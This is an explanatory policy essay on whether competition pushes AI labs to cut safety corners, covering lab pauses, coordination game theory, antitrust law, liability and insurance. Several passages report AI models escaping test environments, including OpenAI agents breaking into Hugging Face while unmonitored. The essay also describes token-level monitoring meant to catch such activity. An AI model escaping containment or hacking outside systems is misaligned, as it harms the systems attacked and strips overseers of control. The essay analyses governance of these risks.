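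These are the promises of a player in the assurance game, who will be careful if the others are. They may rarely bind. In November 2026 Amodei described American labs as rarely more than a few months apart, which makes clear evidence of a safe lead hard to get. Strong evidence about every competitor's precautions is probably even harder to get. A revision in April clarified that Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances, but it doesn't commit the company to doing so.

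The policies are good evidence that labs expect to be at a disadvantage if they act alone on safety, and Anthropic's is the clearest case of a lab weakening a safety promise and naming competition as the reason. They are weaker evidence that labs take fewer precautions as a result. A company may never use an exception it has written for itself, and competition would be a convenient excuse for a company that wanted to go faster for other reasons.

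### Lapses and pauses in 2026

The best-documented lapse came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. He did not cite pressure from rivals, though a hurried company might well make such a mistake.

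Other signs of haste are ambiguous. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes automated tests that can keep up with more frequent model improvements, alongside slower studies by experts. Release schedules evidently influenced how OpenAI tests, but automation can make testing faster without making it worse.

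There is at least as much evidence of labs slowing down. In early August OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra, a forthcoming model with strong hacking abilities, and delayed its wider release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). By 18 August it had also paused training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes this to the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might warrant a "Critical" rating. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that rating, which the company had never given a model before.

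OpenAI also has a new monitoring system that checks every token (a word or piece of a word) a model processes and should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The system adds about 20 percent to the computing a run needs, Constantin reports, and OpenAI now requires it for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on all its most capable models. A rival that skipped it could do a fifth more training with the same chips. This is the kind of penalty that premise 2 describes, and OpenAI accepted it though no rule required it. But it did so only after an embarrassing accident, and its own framework already called for a halt if a model became "Critical".

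Anthropic's restraint in the autumn is stronger evidence against premise 2, because Amodei says that no incident prompted the largest step. Anthropic put off pre-training its next generation of models, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, from November to January. It wanted the time to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists several other measures:

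- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, which delayed some launches.
- It moved dozens of technical staff from building capabilities to safety and security work, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capabilities leads.
- After training any model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using that model in research to improve future ones.

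The pause in releases costs revenue, but it doesn't necessarily slow the race, because a lab can keep using an unreleased model to build the next one. The later start to training, the staff transfers and the 14-day wait do more to slow development. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones.

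Outsiders have reason to ask how much the six-week pause set Anthropic back. One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. A third, RogerDearnaley, thought the transfers of researchers showed that Anthropic was making a real sacrifice, but also noted that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much. If so, the pause set Anthropic back less relative to OpenAI than six weeks suggests. Anthropic may have been careful partly because its main rival had already slowed down, which would fit the assurance game and the copying in the experiment.

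Anthropic's September commitment to embedded evaluators was unilateral too. OpenAI soon matched it, and in November began a pilot with four outside organisations, described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This looks like a "race to the top", but the White House accord that the labs signed in between also encouraged such steps, so Anthropic's example may not be the only cause.

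### Other reasons to hurry

A lab with no rivals would still have reasons to rush. Investors want early returns, and a company about to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic is, has a particular reason to show growth. A rule that applied to every lab would keep investors from moving their money to a less careful competitor, but they would still want early returns.

Overconfidence is another possible cause, and Pachocki's admission is fairly direct evidence for it. Overconfidence also makes rules harder to write. If the law required monitoring only for models that their makers considered dangerous, OpenAI's mistake could still have left the escaped model unmonitored.

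Some developers may hurry because they think the risk is small, but Amodei and Musk have both given high estimates of it. They more likely hurry because each trusts himself more than his rivals. RogerDearnaley gives the example of a lab that believes AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if the lab builds it quickly itself, but only 60 percent if someone else does. Even if it didn't care about profit, that lab would have reason not to stop alone. This motive does depend on rivals, but every lab can believe it would do better than the others, and they can't all be right.

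### How large the competitive effect seems to be

In 2026, each of the two leading labs slowed down on its own for weeks at a time. This rules out the strongest version of premise 2, that no company can slow down unless its rivals do too. Amodei says that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead to act on its mission, though outsiders can't easily check how much.

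Competition seems to limit how long such restraint lasts. The best clue is that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a longer wait for everyone than Anthropic has adopted alone. Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days before a new model can help to develop the next, while he proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, VandeHei and Allen report, which is four to six times as long. If he would accept the longer wait once his rivals had to, competition explains most of the difference. This estimate comes from one company, and Amodei is arguing for the law and calls the 14 days an experiment that he may extend. I would still give it more weight than the experiment with volunteers, because it concerns the same decision at a real lab.

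Much of the other evidence that would answer this question is inside the companies. Outsiders can't see how long a lab meant to test a model before a rival announced one, or when it had planned to start a training run. Even employees may not see all the evidence. Since July, Anthropic has had to show the complete versions of its risk reports to only 200 of its staff. Before that, everyone with ordinary clearance could read them. Embedded evaluators could supply some of the missing evidence by comparing a lab's plans with what it later did, but the lab would have made those plans with its rivals in mind.

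## Can the companies agree among themselves to slow down?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each slowed down alone for a few weeks. They might slow down for longer if they agreed to do it together, since neither would lose ground to the other, and they would not have to wait for a law. Premise 3 is that such an agreement would not hold. A promise alone doesn't change what a company gains by going faster. If the two labs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma promise each other to be careful, the one that breaks its promise still gets 8 points instead of 6.

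### What makes an agreement steadier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked out what would have to change. All three were at OpenAI at the time. By cooperation they mean that each company keeps up an acceptable level of spending on safety, while it goes on competing in everything else. A company should cooperate if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

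Here *p* is the chance it gives to its rival cooperating, and the other letters are its payoffs: *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it cheats alone and *d* if both cheat. Each letter gives one condition that favours cooperation:

- **High trust:** each company thinks the other will probably cooperate (*p* is high).
- **Shared upside:** both gain a lot if both cooperate (*a* is high).
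- **Low exposure:** a company that cooperates alone doesn't lose much (*b* is not too low).
- **Low advantage:** a company that cheats alone doesn't gain much (*c* is low).
- **Shared downside:** both suffer if both cheat (*d* is low).

In the earlier assurance game, where the payoffs were 6, 1, 5 and 3, a lab had to be more than two thirds sure that its rival would choose care before choosing care itself. Changing any one of the four payoffs by one point in favor of care lowers that threshold to one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, where *c*, the payoff from cheating, is 8, trusting the rival doesn't make care the better choice until *c* falls below the payoff from mutual care.

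Companies are more likely to cooperate when each would gain little by breaking an agreement that the others keep. AI labs do badly on this condition, because the leading American labs are closely matched, which Askell and colleagues expect to make cooperation harder. Cooperation is also more likely when every company would be harmed if none cooperated. The labs do better here, at least if their executives believe what they say about catastrophe.

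When one company visibly trusts another more, the other has reason to return the trust, and distrust spreads the same way. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can also punish cheating later, so Askell and colleagues think a single-round game makes the problem look worse than it is. Fudenberg and Koh find that two firms can sustain pacing without a government, but this result depends on this kind of response.

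But companies can respond only to breaches they recognise. An agreement to take "adequate" precautions doesn't define exactly what counts as a breach, and a company may fall short without meaning to, as OpenAI did when it left the escaped model unmonitored. If rivals mistook such a lapse for cheating, they might start racing again, but forgiving every lapse would encourage companies to break the agreement deliberately.

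### Chemicals and nuclear power

Two American industries tried to regulate themselves after disasters. Chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's main trade association required members to accept its codes of good practice, but in the early years nobody from outside checked that members followed the codes, and the association didn't expel those that fell short.

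*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared toxic emissions from members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with those from other chemical firms and found that members improved no faster. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) matched members' plants with similar plants of non-members and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent. Companies could apparently benefit from the programme's reputation without paying for cleaner plants.

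The nuclear industry did better. Plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It inspects plants and spreads good practice among them. Askell and colleagues suggest that INPO may have succeeded because it has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency that can monitor the programme and impose real penalties.

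The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how INPO and the commission worked together. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. Its criticism had much more force once the government had closed the plant.

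The nuclear and AI industries differ in more than regulation. In the 1980s most nuclear operators were local monopolies, so a careful one didn't lose customers to a careless one. Operators also knew that another accident anywhere might close all their plants. When INPO began, they therefore had little to gain over each other by neglecting safety and a lot to lose together. AI labs also have a lot to lose together, but a less careful lab can gain an advantage over the others. Competition would not necessarily have undermined INPO, though. Catherine Hausman, in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), found that safety did not get worse at plants that passed to owners selling power in competitive markets, although the commission still regulated those owners.

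### What the labs promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test models before release, to share information about risks and to protect model weights from theft. Nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on their public conduct. The average score was just over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. The average for protecting weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

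These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company that protected its weights well without saying so would have scored badly. But its rivals would also have been unable to tell whether the company had kept its promise, which is enough to weaken an agreement.

None of the 2023 promises concerned speed. In May 2024, 16 companies came closer when they accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. They also agreed to publish their policies before the next summit, in February 2025. Most of the leading American labs did so, though xAI had only a draft, and several other signatories missed the deadline.

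The labs have already agreed on paper to stop in some circumstances. But each sets its own threshold and judges whether it has crossed it, and nobody can penalise a signatory that drops a commitment, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the latest agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). It followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia signed for the companies (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety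 Accord*). Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers did not sign.

The text takes up a single page. It describes four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, both in training and in use. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems unprompted.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
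3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The text leaves open whether the four layers should one day become law.

The accord has no penalties and, as Gan points out, doesn't limit how fast labs develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He also said a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

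The signatories and their audience disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Industries sometimes regulate themselves to prevent government regulation, and an accord that satisfies the president's advisers could prevent it even if some signatories want a law.

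The fourth layer may be the most useful, because a board committee that hears directly from the safety team and an outside auditor can learn of warnings that executives dismiss. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, people at OpenAI saw the danger but could not make the company act.

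The accord's effect on what the labs do is hard to judge. OpenAI's pilot of embedded evaluators fits the third layer, but OpenAI had promised before the signing to admit them, and the Associated Press noted that companies were already taking some of the other steps or had committed to them. The accord doesn't require anyone to publish audit results, so outsiders can't use them to compare the signatories.

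Even if every lab complied fully with the accord, labs would still be rewarded for moving fast. In Gan's model, if every lab spends five times as much of its compute on safety, the labs respond by racing harder, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 percent. The accord could still help with a later slowdown, because auditors who can confirm that a lab has working controls might also learn to confirm that it has slowed down. As it stands, the accord is more like Responsible Care with outside auditors than like INPO.

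### The antitrust problem

A firmer agreement might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds almost automatically, such as pacts to fix prices or limit output. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition. A pact to postpone better models would deprive customers of a product they want, so it resembles a limit on output, whatever its motive.

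Safety is a weak antitrust defence because of the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with clients who had not yet chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do cheap, careless work that made buildings dangerous. The Court ruled that a defendant can't justify restraining competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and said that such arguments should be made to Congress.

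The engineers' argument was very close to premise 1. If a lab defended a pact by telling a judge that competition makes AI unsafe, it would be using the defence that the Court rejected.

Antitrust regulators have reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors to slow down. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring since the 1950s to hold back devices that reduce exhaust pollution. The companies had agreed to share their research and introduce the devices together, so none had to fear a rival with a cleaner car. They settled without admitting guilt. Their agreement delayed a safety improvement, and an agreement among AI labs could do the same if it covered safety research as well as capabilities.

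On 21 September 2026, nine days after Amodei's essay and the other leaders' replies, plaintiffs in a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, since merely saying or doing similar things isn't illegal. Any written pact to slow down would be evidence of such an agreement.

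Antitrust law also makes an agreement less stable. Companies normally make promises reliable by signing a contract that requires whoever breaks it to pay damages. In the prisoner's dilemma, damages worth more than 2 points would make care the better choice whatever the rival did. But courts don't enforce illegal contracts, so a lab could not sue a rival for breaking a pact that violated the Sherman Act.

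### What is lawful already, and what would cure the rest

Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives AI labs more room for joint safety work than the antitrust debate suggests. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge joint research and technical standard-setting by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in advance face lower damages if they lose an antitrust suit. Labs can therefore usually develop shared tests, study failures together and warn each other of attacks, as long as they don't discuss prices or product plans. They may also lobby together for a law that slows them all down, because courts protect joint petitions to government even when the petitioners want less competition.

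An agreement to slow down is the hard case. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they can slow down together. The administration accuses them of "moat-digging", or seeking protection from competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and an exemption at the same time. But the two requests can be consistent, because a company might want a law eventually and permission to coordinate until Congress passes one.

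Antitrust specialists mostly oppose an exemption too, judging by the unnamed experts whose answers appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most often, they wanted the agencies to issue guidance instead. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would challenge a particular plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. One expert preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it when the technology changes, while Congress might write rules that soon go out of date. Another opposed an exemption and wanted the government to regulate developers in advance, because they had shown that they lacked the incentive to make AI safe.

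Guidance from the Justice Department would not fully solve the problem, because customers could still sue. Companies need a statute to protect them, and one may already exist. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors to meet a threat to national defence, and gives those who follow them a defence against antitrust claims. Officials must approve the agreement and supervise the meetings. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used Section 708 in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. It is unclear whether a slowdown in AI would qualify, and this administration seems unlikely to try.

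A new exemption could copy that supervision. To avoid repeating the carmakers' case, Congress could limit the exemption to the pace of capability research, exclude prices and safety research, and set an expiry date. The labs could then sign a contract that provides for inspections and damages, and courts could enforce it. This would remove much of the reason for premise 3 without requiring a regulator to decide how fast each lab may go.

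An agreement among the companies would bind only those that signed it. A company that stayed out could race while the others slowed down, gaining the same advantage as a signatory that cheated, but without breaking any promise. The signatories could make their slowdown conditional on every serious competitor joining, but then any one competitor could block it by refusing. A government can bind a company that refuses to sign, at least within its own borders.

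## Can liability, insurance and customers do the job without new rules?

A company that refuses to join a pact still has to keep its customers, recruit staff and answer to the courts. Free-market critics, who reject premise 1, think these pressures are enough and a new rule would mostly add costs. They rely on existing law that binds every company, mainly tort law, which lets people sue whoever wrongfully injured them.

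### The free-market case

A business won't trust its accounts to a model that makes up figures. Cristian Trout points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) that a lab would therefore gain a large advantage over its rivals by solving "hallucination", where a model presents invented claims as fact. For problems like this one, competition gives labs a reason to fund safety research.

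Courts can make companies pay for harm that customers ignore. Under a negligence rule, a company pays if it took less than reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. In theory, either rule gives a company reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and no official has to work out which precautions those are. The company doesn't have to trust its rivals either, because they face the same courts. Perfect liability would make each lab bear all the danger it created. In Gan's model, that change sharply reduced capability research.

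Courts have already started to apply existing law to AI. *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, gives the example of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court allowed negligence claims against a chatbot developer to proceed after a teenager's suicide.

Insurers take on the risk of a lawsuit in exchange for a yearly premium. They can charge careless clients more, inspect them or refuse to cover them. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and most American local governments now adopt model codes from private bodies like it, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Congress debated cybersecurity legislation for decades and passed only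 narrow laws. CSIS argues that insurers' requirements determined what companies did in the meantime.

Fire insurers also backed the most famous private certifier, Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 by testing the dangers of electricity, then a new technology. Its mark now appears on billions of products.

Defenders of the market add that a government regulator would know too little to do better. Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that many proposed rules identified powerful models by thresholds that would have missed the first "reasoning" models, even though they were plainly at the frontier. He also doubts that Congress would fund a regulator properly. Both parties support the work of the agency that enforces export controls on AI chips, yet it is short of money and uses outdated computers. And he argues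 that a central regulator would give every profession that AI threatens, from lawyers to teachers, a single place to lobby for restrictions. The App Association, an industry lobby, warns that only the current leaders may be able to afford the compliance costs of early rules.

Free-market advocates are divided over the courts. The R Street Institute, another think tank, argues that modern tort law imposes a "litigation tax" without making people safer. Ball calls tort liability America's default way of governing frontier AI, but notes that only about half the money awarded reaches the victims, compared with about 85 percent under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. He would hold a lab liable if its model escaped from a test and defrauded people, but not if a customer used the model for fraud, just as the victims of a telephone swindle can't sue the phone company. He doesn't think existing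 law is enough, and proposes a system of private regulators instead.

### The race to the top

Amodei wants legislation, but his "race to the top" is a market theory too. It works mainly through recruiting. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice there, and Amodei asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

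Competition for recruits could protect people whom customer pressure does not, because a researcher may care about strangers who will never buy anything from the lab. But it can spread only practices that recruits can see from outside, and the main evidence of its strength is Amodei's own account.

Amodei admits that a leading lab has more power to get other labs to improve their practices, but also accelerates the field by staying ahead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better practices, and draws its rivals into both. He thinks this is a poor trade because even the best current practices are "woefully inadequate". Amodei accepts that a lab can also set an example from second place, but he thinks it would have less influence there. Nobody has measured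 how much Anthropic has sped up its rivals or how much safer it has made them, so their disagreement depends largely on how good each man thinks the best practices are.

### Which harms markets handle well

Trout, who works for an AI insurer, sorts accidents by who suffers them and by how large and frequent they are. His examples from AI are roughly these:

| | The victim is a customer | The victim is a stranger |
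| --- | --- | --- |
| **Small and frequent** | A user takes a chatbot's bad advice and suffers a minor harm | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted work |
| **Large and rare** | An AI coding agent adds a bug that shuts down a client's systems | A model escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes |

Markets handle the bad advice best, because customers notice it and can leave, and each complaint shows the developer what to fix. Copyright holders can't punish a lab by taking their business elsewhere, but they can sue, and Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit. A large client can demand tests and guarantees before it signs a contract for the coding agent.

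The escaped model is much harder for a market to deal with. Its victims have no contract with the lab, and a careless lab may go years without an accident and so look as safe as a careful one. The damage may also cost more than the lab can pay. Trout published this example seven months before OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face.

### Four tests for choosing between courts and regulators

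Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) sets out economists' standard way to decide which harms to leave to the courts. It compares liability and regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, what each system costs to run, whether victims will sue, and whether the injurer can pay.

Liability has an advantage over regulation when companies understand their risks better than officials do, and labs know more about their models than any agency does. But the threat of a lawsuit can make a lab careful only about dangers it recognises, and OpenAI underestimated the model that escaped.

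Liability also costs less to enforce than regulation. Inspectors have to visit both careful and careless companies, while courts examine a company's conduct only after someone has suffered harm. Shavell (2013), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, shows that this saving is inherent in negligence law. For frontier AI the saving is probably small, because a regulator would have only a few labs to inspect.

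Liability works less well when victims can't identify who harmed them or prove it in court. Someone who falls ill from an engineered virus may never learn which AI model, if any, helped make it. If AI agents from many companies cause a crash together, Trout thinks courts are unlikely to hold the developers liable, because victims would struggle to prove who caused what.

Victims also cannot sue over the race itself. A lab that catches up with the leaders may cause them to hurry and take less care, but the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) considers it neither appropriate nor feasible to make that lab pay for the resulting harm. This matters a great deal for premise 1 because, even if every lab paid for all its own accidents, each would still want the prize for getting ahead, which was the stronger cause of racing in Gan's main case.

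Liability for the largest harms most clearly fails the last test, ability to pay. Shavell concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents, while activities with serious hazards to health or the environment also need direct regulation. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), he found that neither tool is always better and that it generally helps to use both. Amodei takes much the same position on AI, opposing any weakening of tort liability but denying that liability alone can ensure safety. Mowshowitz quotes him with approval.

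### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose a lab is worth $300 billion, the value investors gave OpenAI in March 2025, and has a 1 percent chance of causing $3 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $30 billion. But the lab can't pay more than it is worth, so the most it can expect to pay is 1 percent of $300 billion, or $3 billion. Other people bear the other nine tenths of the expected harm. Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof.

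If the lab could halve the risk by spending $5 billion, it would prevent $15 billion of expected harm, so the precaution would be worth buying. But the lab would save only $1.5 billion in expected damages, so it would refuse if it cared only about profit. The incentive weakens further as the possible harm grows. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Gabriel Weil, 2026) puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. For a disaster that costly, the lab would expect to pay less than 2 percent of the harm.

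Liability also treats competitors unequally. If a company worth $3 trillion ran the same risk, it could expect to pay the full $30 billion, ten times as much as the smaller lab. The gap is realistic, because in 2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were each worth trillions while Anthropic was worth about $60 billion. So for the largest harms, a company with less to lose has an advantage because it can expect to pay less for being careless.

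Trout thinks start-ups fear falling behind their rivals more than they fear a rare and uncertain lawsuit. He had expected insolvency to be the main flaw in the labs' incentives and was surprised to find that it wasn't. The technology giants could easily pay a bill of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company, though some start-ups could not. But he guessed that Altman and Musk wouldn't behave much differently even if their companies had to keep that much cash in reserve.

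That supports premise 1, since it means competition can outweigh liability even when a company can pay. It doesn't solve the insolvency problem, because $20 billion is less than 1 percent of the harm in the example.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would require labs to carry insurance for harm they cause to others. An insurer that had to pay for a lab's accidents would have a strong reason to inspect the lab, charge more for opaque models and require fixes before renewing the policy. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay, so it would not have to judge which models were safe.

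Insurers have been pulling back from covering AI. CSIS reports that state commissioners have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. OpenAI can reportedly buy only about $300 million of cover. Insurers can't easily see which models their clients use or whether safeguards exist, and one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once.

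Even a $20 billion policy would barely change the incentives in the example. If it paid out after the lab had used up its own assets, the lab and insurer together could expect to pay $3.2 billion instead of $3 billion. Weil accepts that insurance can't price the most extreme risks, but he argues that precautions against smaller accidents, such as better containment and closer monitoring, would also prevent many of the larger ones. The Hugging Face break-in supports his argument, because a lab that had monitored its model to avoid a hacking claim would also have been better protected against something worse. But an insurer would have much less reason to look for a danger that didn't cause smaller accidents first.

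Insurance would need a new rule too. Labs have little reason to insure against damages they could never pay, so both Weil and Trout want legislation to require it. That requirement would apply to all labs, and insurers would do much of the regulator's work.

### Making near misses expensive

Courts can't collect damages after a disaster that bankrupts the defendant. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes collecting damages earlier. If an AI system did limited harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, the court would make the lab pay punitive damages, a sum on top of compensation for the victim's loss, to reflect that risk.

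In the example, the lab already expects to pay $3 billion of the $30 billion, so damages for near misses would have to add $27 billion in expected payments. If the chance of a near miss was 20 percent, an award of $135 billion would be enough, and the lab could pay it. At 5 percent, the award would have to be $540 billion, and the lab would again be unable to pay. The method can fully correct this lab's incentives only if near misses are at least nine times as likely as the catastrophe. LawAI acknowledges that liability works poorly for risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots.

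A court would also have to estimate how likely a disaster that never happened had been, and how much harm it would have done. If regulators know too little to estimate these, judges and juries probably do too.

### Private regulators that compete for clients

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a different division of labour in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the required results and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each AI developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find better or cheaper methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any that performed badly.

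Under Ball's voluntary version, a lab that met a private body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Connecticut enacted a pilot in 2026 that lets the state approve up to five such bodies, though their certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it.

Under this plan, developers might choose the most lenient regulator. Weil compares it to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks and other issuers of securities could shop around for a good rating. He argues that Underwriters Laboratories avoided this problem at first because it answered to insurers, who lost money when buildings burned, and later because the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it might hurt. People who could be harmed by AI they didn't buy have no such influence over who certifies it.

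*Trust AI Regulation* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models how users, developers and regulators interact. In the model, a regulator collects the same fee whether or not it enforces the rules, and enforcement costs money, so it always does better by not enforcing them. Heavier penalties for unsafe developers don't help, because a regulator that skips enforcement never imposes them.

The model has two remedies. The government can reward private regulators for catching unsafe developers, or users can refuse AI products whose regulator has a bad reputation. Rewards require a government that can tell good regulators from bad ones, and Weil points out that a government with that much expertise would have less need for private regulators. Refusal by users works only if enforcement isn't too expensive, and it relies on people who may not care about harm to strangers.

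### How nuclear power combined the tools

American nuclear power faced the insolvency problem in the 1950s. A serious reactor accident could cost more than operators or insurers could pay, and both said they needed government backing. Congress responded with the Price–Anderson Act of 1957. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the system as a combination of strict liability for operators, private and public insurance, and a federal backstop.

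The Act also capped what operators could owe, at $560 million from 1959 to 1982, according to *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020). A cap affects incentives in the same way as insolvency, because an operator has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond the most it can owe. Congress accepted this weakness to get the industry started and to guarantee victims some money.

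CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar backstop for AI. But an AI accident may be harder to define than a radiation leak, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns of disputes over which incidents the insurance should cover.

When one nuclear reactor has an accident, the operators of all the others also have to contribute to the costs. Weil suggests that frontier labs could share the cost of catastrophes in the same way. If five labs worth $300 billion each did so, victims of the $3 trillion disaster could collect up to $1.5 trillion instead of $300 billion. The lab at fault would still lose no more than its own $300 billion, so sharing costs would not give it any more reason to be careful. But each of its rivals would expect to lose up to $3 billion from its carelessness, so they would have a reason to demand inspections.

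Congress never relied on these financial incentives alone to keep reactors safe. Operators also needed a licence, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a dangerous plant before it harmed anyone, as it did at Peach Bottom.

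## What must a rule contain to remove the penalty for restraint?

Premise 4 is that a rule binding every competitor removes the penalty for care. A law can do this only if each lab expects to lose more than it gains by breaking it. We can use the earlier prisoner's dilemma to work out how large that loss must be. In that game, each lab gets 6 points if both are careful and 3 if both are fast. If only one is fast, it gets 8 and the careful lab gets 1.

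### What cheating has to cost

Suppose the law requires care and fines a fast lab *F* points, and the regulator catches a fast lab with probability *d*. The lab then expects to pay *dF*. If its rival is careful, speed is worth 8 − *dF* and care is worth 6. If its rival is fast, speed is worth 3 − *dF* and care is worth 1. Either way, care is the better choice when

*dF* > 2.

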